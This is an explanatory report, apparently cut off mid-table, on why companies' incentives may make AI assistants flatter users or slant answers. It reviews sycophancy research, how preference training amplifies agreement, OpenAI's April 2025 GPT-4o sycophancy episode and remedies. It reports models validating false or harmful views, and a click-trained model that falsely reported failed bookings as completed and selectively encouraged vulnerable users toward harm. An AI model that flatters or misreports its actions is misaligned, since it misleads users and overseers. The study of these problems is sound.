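# Commercial incentives and impartial AI assistants: why companies might flatter users, and whether regulation can reward even-handed and truthful ones

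## What is an impartial assistant, and who might not want one?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and does tasks for a user. The companies that make these assistants earn money from subscriptions, advertising, and contracts with businesses and governments. An impartial assistant would be truthful about facts and even-handed about contested values, regardless of who is asking or paying. None of the paying customers necessarily wants exactly that. Users may prefer to hear that they are right, and advertisers, businesses and governments may prefer that users adopt a particular view.

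Suppose a city council is considering a higher minimum wage. Dana, who waits tables, hopes the increase is a good idea, and Luis, who owns a small café, hopes it isn't. Each asks an assistant whether the city should raise it, and the wording of each question shows which answer they hope for.

### The facts and the weighing

Part of their question is factual, namely how a higher minimum wage affects pay and jobs. Economists often answer with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the affected workers' pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected estimates from 88 studies and found a median of −0.13 among the 72 published in academic journals. At that median, a 10 percent rise in the affected group's pay reduces its employment by about 1.3 percent, and the job losses cancel roughly 13 percent of the potential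 gain in earnings.

Individual studies of the minimum wage disagree about its effect on jobs. Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, compared US states that raised their minimum with states that stayed at the federal floor. Restaurant pay grew about 7.7 percent more in the first group, while restaurant employment changed by 0.3 percent, give or take 3.3. But Lise and Nath, in *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities*, found that the increases in Minneapolis and Saint Paul cut employment substantially in restaurants, retail and health. For California's $20 fast-food minimum, *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* reports elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26, depending on the data and method. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, have reopened the debate over whether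 the best research designs show very little effect on jobs.

Even if all of that were settled precisely, Dana and Luis could still disagree about how many lost jobs a raise for everyone else is worth, and whether a city should be setting wages at all. Those questions can't be answered with payroll data. Nath, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, described "huge trade-offs" to the Miami Herald, with some workers gaining and many others losing jobs, and then asked, "So the question is, what do you do?"

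Because the facts are unsettled, an assistant can please Dana or Luis by choosing which study to cite, without saying anything false.

### Four ways to answer

| Kind of answer | To Dana, who hopes for yes | To Luis, who hopes for no |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Yes. In states that raised their minimum, restaurant pay went up and jobs barely moved. | No. After Minneapolis and Saint Paul raised theirs, restaurants and shops cut jobs. |
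| Slanted (here, to the left) | Yes. Workers deserve a living wage, and the scare stories about jobs come from business lobbies. | The same answer. |
| Falsely balanced | Some economists favour increases and others oppose them. The debate continues. | The same answer. |
| Impartial | Pay would probably rise for most low-paid workers. Most published studies find modest job losses, but one of two Midwestern cities found substantial ones in restaurants. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how you weigh the people who lose work against those who gain, and here is the best case each side makes. | The same substance, perhaps with more about a café's payroll. |

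Sycophancy means moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear, and away from what the model's own evidence supports. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) define this precisely in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. Let *t* be the distance between what the user expects and the model's best estimate, and let *r*(*t*) be the distance between what the user expects and the answer the user gets. The answer is sycophantic if |*r*(*t*)| < |*t*|, and it exaggerates if |*r*(*t*)| > |*t*|. Say Luis expects an elasticity of −0.5, and the assistant's best estimate is −0.13, so *t* is 0.37. An answer of −0.3 is sycophantic, and an answer of zero exaggerates.

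The standard there is the model's own evidence, so an honest mistake doesn't count as sycophancy, and neither does agreeing with a user who is right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift damages the accuracy or independence of the reasoning.

One way to catch the behaviour is to play both Dana and Luis. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did this on 18 topics, voicing each of two opposing stances 20 times to a model told to act as a casual friend. The model sided with cat people and with dog people at least 95 percent of the time. On the shape of the Earth, it always endorsed one stance and never the other. On remote work, it agreed with one side 100 percent of the time and with the other 10 percent. Any fault there isn't sycophancy, because the model favoured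 the same side whichever stance it was given.

Slant is a consistent tilt of that kind toward one political side, and it need not involve falsehood either. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to check answers for four ways of favouring a side: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded wording or hedging only one side's claims, leaving out one side's facts, and adding moral verdicts that the evidence does not support.

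The same four devices can serve sycophancy. When the user voiced an opinion, the share of answers that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 percent across 13 models. Luis might not even need to voice one. Given only a description of the user's political type, all 13 models shifted toward the side they associated with it, and the resulting answers looked more balanced than those that followed a stated opinion. (The panel's scores matched human ratings only moderately in a check of 100 answers, so the direction of these results deserves more trust than the exact percentages.)

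False balance is harder to spot because it looks like a virtue. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two versions: short encyclopedia-style prose with almost no content, and long lists of points from both sides that avoid any assessment. The opposite error is to give a weak factual claim the same weight as a strong one for the sake of symmetry. Truthfulness rules that out, because it means saying what the evidence supports on questions that have a factual answer. Even-handedness applies to the remaining, contested questions, and it means treating opposing positions with equal care, depth and willingness to help.

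The usual test of impartiality is to ask an assistant for the best case for a proposal, then for the best case against it, and compare the answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores such pairs on even-handedness, refusals and hedging, using a rubric from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### What experts count as sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions of sycophancy, most of which describe insincere flattery of the powerful by someone who hopes to gain from it. But a flattering tone is different from an answer changed to please the user. An assistant could congratulate Luis on a brilliant question and then give him the impartial answer, or drily tell him exactly what he hoped to hear.

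Researchers use "sycophancy" for both, and for other behaviours too. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered models openly giving in on checkable claims, while just one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities or status.

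They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). In a separate question, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. This agreement is less impressive because the respondents publish on sycophancy or closely related topics, and 47 of them had written papers in the review. Individual researchers differed considerably over which behaviours count as sycophantic. The reliability of any single expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the ranking averaged over the whole group was very stable, with a reliability of 0.96.

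Experts rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open (an average rating of 1.13) or implicit (1.20), so both selective answers in the table would count. When the deference was to the person, they rated open praise as sycophantic (1.15) but subtler forms as hardly so (0.14).

The definition of sycophancy matters to anyone who wants to rank assistants or write a rule about them. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models cave in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranked it the least. Definitions also differ on whether a model can be sycophantic when the user is correct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, which would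 include affirming a correct user, whereas Cheng and Reshidi's definition would exclude it.

### Is neutrality possible?

No assistant can be completely impartial. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that every way of handling a political topic takes some kind of position. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

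An assistant answering a question about the minimum wage has to choose its topic, wording and defaults. If it discusses only the wage floor, it leaves out tax credits and other ways of helping low-paid workers. It also has to choose what to call the policy, since "living wage" and "price control on labour" can describe the same ordinance. Its defaults determine which effect comes first, how long the answer is, and what happens if the user never asks for the other side.

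The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he considered neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". A company could sincerely aim at neutrality and follow a fair procedure, and its assistant could still leave voters leaning one way.

Some answers are still less biased than others. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they compare eight ways to approximate it. Refusing to answer is safe and treats the sides alike, but it is useless to Dana and Luis. Presenting every reasonable view informs them both, but it risks overwhelming them and creating false balance.

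Two of the eight contradict each other. Under "uniform neutrality" the assistant gives everyone the same answer, while under "reflective neutrality" it mirrors each user's own bias so that the company imposes no view of its own. Respect for users' choices is a real argument for reflective neutrality, but as a business policy it is very hard to tell apart from sycophancy, and an assistant that is impartial in the sense defined above has to reject it.

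Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a measurement in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They consider only answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and define the most neutral as the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, between the two sides' approval scores. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 contested issues, including the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. It was the most neutral of the eight types of answer on 60 percent of the issues.

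Balanced approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. If half the public held a false belief about what happened to jobs in Saint Paul, the method could reward an answer that went along with that belief. Stray and colleagues tested it only on questions of value and left factual disputes to later studies, though they hypothesise that having to win approval from both sides will encourage accuracy. Some people also reject the premise. One participant complained of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

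Other standards start from the question. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts settled on a flowchart that sorts a prompt by type, applies rules for that type, and ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". Some disagreement about definitions also need not change the result of a comparison. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models judge paired encyclopedia articles against a standard modelled on Wikipedia's policy of proportionate coverage and a clear line between fact and opinion. When the definition was deleted from the instructions, the models still favoured the same side of the comparison almost every time. That could partly reflect a notion of neutrality the models had already learned from Wikipedia, but it suggests that the verdicts don't depend on one contestable sentence in the instructions.

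### Who gains from a tilted answer

Some users may not want an impartial assistant. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5 percent of experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, but users themselves are more divided. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions and found that constant praise irritated many people, while others, often isolated or in distress, sought affirmation.

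It is unclear whether companies exploit that taste on purpose. The security writer Schneier argues in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that sycophancy is a "design decision by the companies", made for profit. Most of the surveyed experts instead named preference training, in which developers train a model on judgements of which of two answers is better, as the primary cause. Both accounts could be true, since a company can notice a side effect and decide to leave it in place. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the firms. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, lists what outsiders would need to know, including whether companies have tested how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect retention and paid conversions.

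The remaining parties want something from the user. An advertiser wants a sale, or sometimes more favorable public opinion. A restaurant chain that buys advertising, for example, has a stake in what Dana and Luis hear about wages. An owner with political views may want to change the views of the whole public. A business customer that builds a company's model into its own product, such as a staff app for that restaurant chain, can write standing instructions that users never see. Governments buy assistants as well as regulate them, and in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI. Such a rule could reduce slant or introduce it, depending on who judges what is neutral.

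Standing instructions affect the stance a model takes. Fu and colleagues used them to give five models political personas. For three of the models, the persona explained between 21 and 25 percent of the variation in the stance of the answers, more than anything about the user did. But the persona had almost no effect on how far a user could then shift the model's stance. An assistant can therefore have its owner's slant and also flatter each user.

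This report uses "belief capture" to mean lasting influence over users' beliefs that serves the company, its owner or its paying customers. It can work by confirming beliefs or by changing them. Confirming beliefs makes money through users, who enjoy it and come back. Changing users' minds against their inclination risks annoying them, so a company has little commercial reason to try unless someone else benefits. Getting a model to try takes little effort. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers needed only a few sentences of instruction to make models try to change the minds of both supporters and opponents of a $15 federal minimum wage.

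An impartial assistant ought to change people's minds fairly often, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of capture. After reading Gemini's ordinary answer on the minimum wage, one participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well."

The two routes also call for different checks. If Dana and Luis compare answers, they will catch an assistant that confirms what each of them already thinks. But an assistant that steers them both the same way will give them matching answers, so to catch it, someone has to make the mirrored requests or check the answer against the studies.

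## How does the pursuit of user approval enter a model's training?

Most of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed sycophancy on preference training. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a scoring model to their choices and trains the assistant to score well. The developer then tests the assistant on a sample of live users and decides whether to release it. Even if nobody asks for flattery, a slight preference for agreement among the raters can be enough to produce it, because the later steps can amplify that preference.

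### From ratings to behaviour

Suppose a rater sees Luis's question about the minimum wage with two answers underneath. One leans toward the "no" he hopes for, the other gives the same facts without leaning, and the rater picks one. Many thousands of such choices go into fitting a reward model, a second language model that gives any answer a single number. The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry formula:

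P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of the two answers. P depends only on the difference between them, which is *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose agreeable answers are as accurate as neutral ones and win 55 percent of the comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This gap is small, and anyone reading the ratings would probably conclude that people barely care whether an answer is agreeable.

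Next the developer adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / *w*)

where *w* is the weight of the penalty. With *w* at 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^2, roughly 7.4. If the original model gave agreeable and neutral answers equally often, the trained one gives them in a ratio of about 88 to 12. The raters were nearly indifferent, and the assistant now flatters Luis almost nine times in ten.

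The outcome depends heavily on the penalty. With *w* at 1, the same gap yields only 55 to 45, which is the raters' own split. The outcome also depends on how often the original model gave the agreeable answer. If it did so one time in a hundred, the same training raises that to about seven in a hundred, so training has much less to amplify where the original model strongly favoured the other answer.

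A cruder method has a similar effect. Without changing the model, the developer can draw several answers to each question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If agreeable and neutral answers are equally likely, and every agreeable answer scores 0.20 above every neutral one, the best of four will be agreeable 15 times in 16, because it is neutral only when all four are.

Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so a few excellent corrections can outweigh a lot of mild flattery. Shapira and colleagues show that under light training the direction of drift depends on the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, not on which type wins more often. Here P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. If agreeing answers win 60 percent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally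 good, they win 54 percent overall. Yet the average is about −0.09, so training pushes away from agreement.

Reward models sometimes score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. The same researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so the procedure does not inherently favour flattery; its effect depends on the reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar problem in current reward models: when a user suggested a wrong answer, every model tested favoured that answer more than 24 percent of the time, and the worst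 did so 63 percent of the time.

### How much do raters like agreement?

The classic evidence comes from an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters rewarded truthfulness too. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55 percent in the example above is fairly realistic.

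The same study tested 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were rating responses to someone else's false belief, so some of what looks like a preference for flattery may be raters failing to spot a well-written falsehood.

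Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's training, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. When the researchers instead picked the best of up to 32 answers, repeating the user's mistakes and deferring to the user on factual questions both became less common. The model was also sycophantic before this stage of training began, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

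Much of this work is limited because it counts agreement with a user who is right as evidence that people like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They graded examples from three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

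| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

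In the remaining pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak, and often strongest where validation is appropriate. This weakens the simple claim that people teach models to flatter because people like flattery, but preference training could still contribute. The researchers audited the choices without training a model on them, and training can amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in each of the first two collections, and a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree with invalid ones too.

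The Chatbot Arena figure should worry a company most, because those raters look most like its customers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters would, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark down an answer that corrects it. The three collections differ in too many other ways to test this conjecture. If it is true, a company that replaces paid annotators with its users' votes saves money but gets a reward that favors sycophancy more.

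Replacing human graders with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 attractive qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training under instructions like these, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test questions, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they were likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

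### Training on users' own reactions

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks cost a company nothing, arrive in enormous numbers, and come from the people it wants to keep. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if a developer trained a model directly on these clicks. They used language models to play the users and repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on the simulated clicks.

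Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly. In political conversations, it agreed strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. A booking assistant learned to report that a booking had gone through when its software had failed, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it.

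The researchers then had only 2 percent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart, and it behaved harmfully only with the 2 percent. Such a problem is hard to detect from average scores, and on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity the model looked the same as the original.

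Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the safety scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

No real people took part in the study, and the researchers call the feedback in one scenario unrealistic. The study shows that a model trained on clicks can learn to find and exploit a susceptible minority if there is one, but it doesn't measure how large that minority is among real users or how real users would click. A few months after the study appeared, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users.

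### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the April update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In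 OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

That is consistent with the arithmetic above. When a developer adds up several rewards, diluting one that penalises flattery has the same effect as adding one that encourages it. But OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the results of removing each change in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

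The update passed most of its checks. It generally did well on fixed sets of questions in areas like mathematics, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small random group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the in-house experts who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and were mostly concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though models were supposed to avoid it under OpenAI's own rules and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

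OpenAI chose to act on favourable numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, and to offer users a choice of personalities. Offering that choice conflicts with the other measures, because some users will choose a personality that flatters them.

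### What usage measures had to do with it

Seven months later, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described the same events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. According to four employees, A/B tests showed that users preferred the answers of an update known internally as HH to those of other candidates, and were more likely to return to it each day.

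The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if nobody counted the channel as part of the formal testing, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew when it released HH.

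The withdrawal was also less complete than it seemed at the time. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG anyway because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, a less validating default model. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, telling staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

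The reporting supports a narrow criticism of OpenAI, which could measure whether people came back but not whether the model was flattering them. The warning about flattery therefore rested on opinion, and the company gave more weight to the return rate. None of this suggests that OpenAI set out to build a flatterer, since its written rules discouraged flattery and it pulled HH within days of release. OpenAI defends its use of the return rate by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but people who return because the model flatters them raise the rate too.

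It is less certain how much usage measures delayed the removal of flattery. They evidently helped HH get released despite testers' doubts, but OpenAI kept GG for its technical abilities. The October memo shows pressure to win users back, but doesn't show that OpenAI restored any sycophancy to do so. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous employees of one company, but the debate over intent mostly lacks such inside accounts. It suggests that the flattery resulted more from neglect under commercial pressure than from design.

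Meta has documented training a model with the declared aim of increasing usage. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which people talk to for entertainment and company. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the rankings. Week-long A/B tests measured how regularly people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the baseline, with the largest gains being 8.8 percent in regularity and 19.4 percent in amount of use.

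Even here, more optimisation wasn't always better. The twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time according to the reward model trained on user conversations, but use fell by 2.9 percent. The team then treated any win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Nie and colleagues found users' clicks and reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, and used two such signals only to help select training examples.

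The study can't establish whether flattery produced those gains. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent over the 15 versions, but the team's main response measures did not include sycophancy. Some of the growth came from adding pictures. People also want different things from a fictional character than from an assistant that answers questions about wages.

### Training and testing against sycophancy

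The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses one. In the worked example that amount is 0.20, equal to the original gap, and it brings the 88-to-12 split back to even. Their proof assumes a detector that reliably recognises endorsement, including endorsement through hedging or selective framing, and they did not train a model with the correction. However, the fix tested in *One Bias After Another* could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

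Anthropic has instead worked on the situations in which its models give in to users. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applied an automatic classifier to about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Sycophancy appeared in 18 percent of conversations in which the user objected to something Claude had said and in 9 percent of the others.

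The company then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give sycophantic answers. During training, the model produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave. This is still preference training, but the reward no longer depends on the user's approval. To test the result, researchers took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder to change course. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics.

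Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say the new training data caused the improvement. The grader was also a Claude model, and people checked only a small subset of its verdicts. Tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, a competitor, provide some outside support. They found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2 to 47.9 percent across 14 models from several companies, with Claude models among those close to zero. Those tests covered Claude versions older than Opus 4.7, so they don't measure the effect of the latest training, but they show that a commercial assistant can score very low on a measure its developer didn't design.

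A model that shows little sycophancy in laboratory tests may still show more in the finished product. Many assistants now keep a profile of each user and place it before the question. When the Meta researchers added a one-paragraph profile that matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens to real users. But a developer who tests for sycophancy with the memory feature switched off will probably underestimate it.

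## Do people choose the assistant that agrees with them?

A company that trains its assistant not to flatter may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. It is harder to establish what people prefer in an actual conversation. In several experiments, people liked and trusted an assistant more when it agreed with them, but in a large experiment across many kinds of decision, they slightly disliked extra agreement.

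### Backing the user or pushing back

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. In another test, the models endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

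The last figure and the results on general requests for advice both leave out answers that didn't explicitly take a side. For the typical model, the advice results are based on 885 of 3,027 questions. A model that is usually noncommittal can therefore still have a high endorsement rate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing model scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. In letters to the other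 person, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50 percent after an endorsing one.

Participants still preferred the endorsing model. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and their likelihood of returning to it 13 percent higher, and they trusted it more. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A warm, human-like tone did not change how people judged their own behaviour or raise their ratings of quality, so they seem to have preferred the endorsement itself. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

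Political conversations show a similar preference. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the methods in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was told to validate their view, told to challenge it, or given no instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

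People consistently preferred the validating chatbot to the challenging one, and chose it when they could. They saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. The validating chatbot also raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. The effects on political attitudes were modest. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

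One of the experiments also tested validation separately from evidence, by having some chatbots offer facts and others only agree or disagree. The change in people's attitudes came from one-sided facts, while their enjoyment of the conversation came from validation.

Both research teams compared an agreeable chatbot with one that pushed back. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The results show that people would rather hear they were right than wrong. But an impartial assistant would side with the user whenever the user was right, so these experiments probably exaggerate what a company would lose by offering one.

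### What happens when an ordinary assistant becomes more agreeable?

One might expect Dana and Luis to end up further apart if each took their question to an agreeable assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, sharing $3 with a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. They took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not hand-pick ones that suited a particular result.

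Each participant faced ten tasks. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversation took about three minutes and began with a ready-made message telling the chatbot how they were leaning, which participants could edit. Participants then made their final choice, and in most tasks real money depended on it.

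The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned toward a higher number, such as a larger gift, with people who leaned toward a lower one. They expressed the gap between the two groups' average choices in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices normally vary.

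| | Gap between opposite-leaning users | Change from no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
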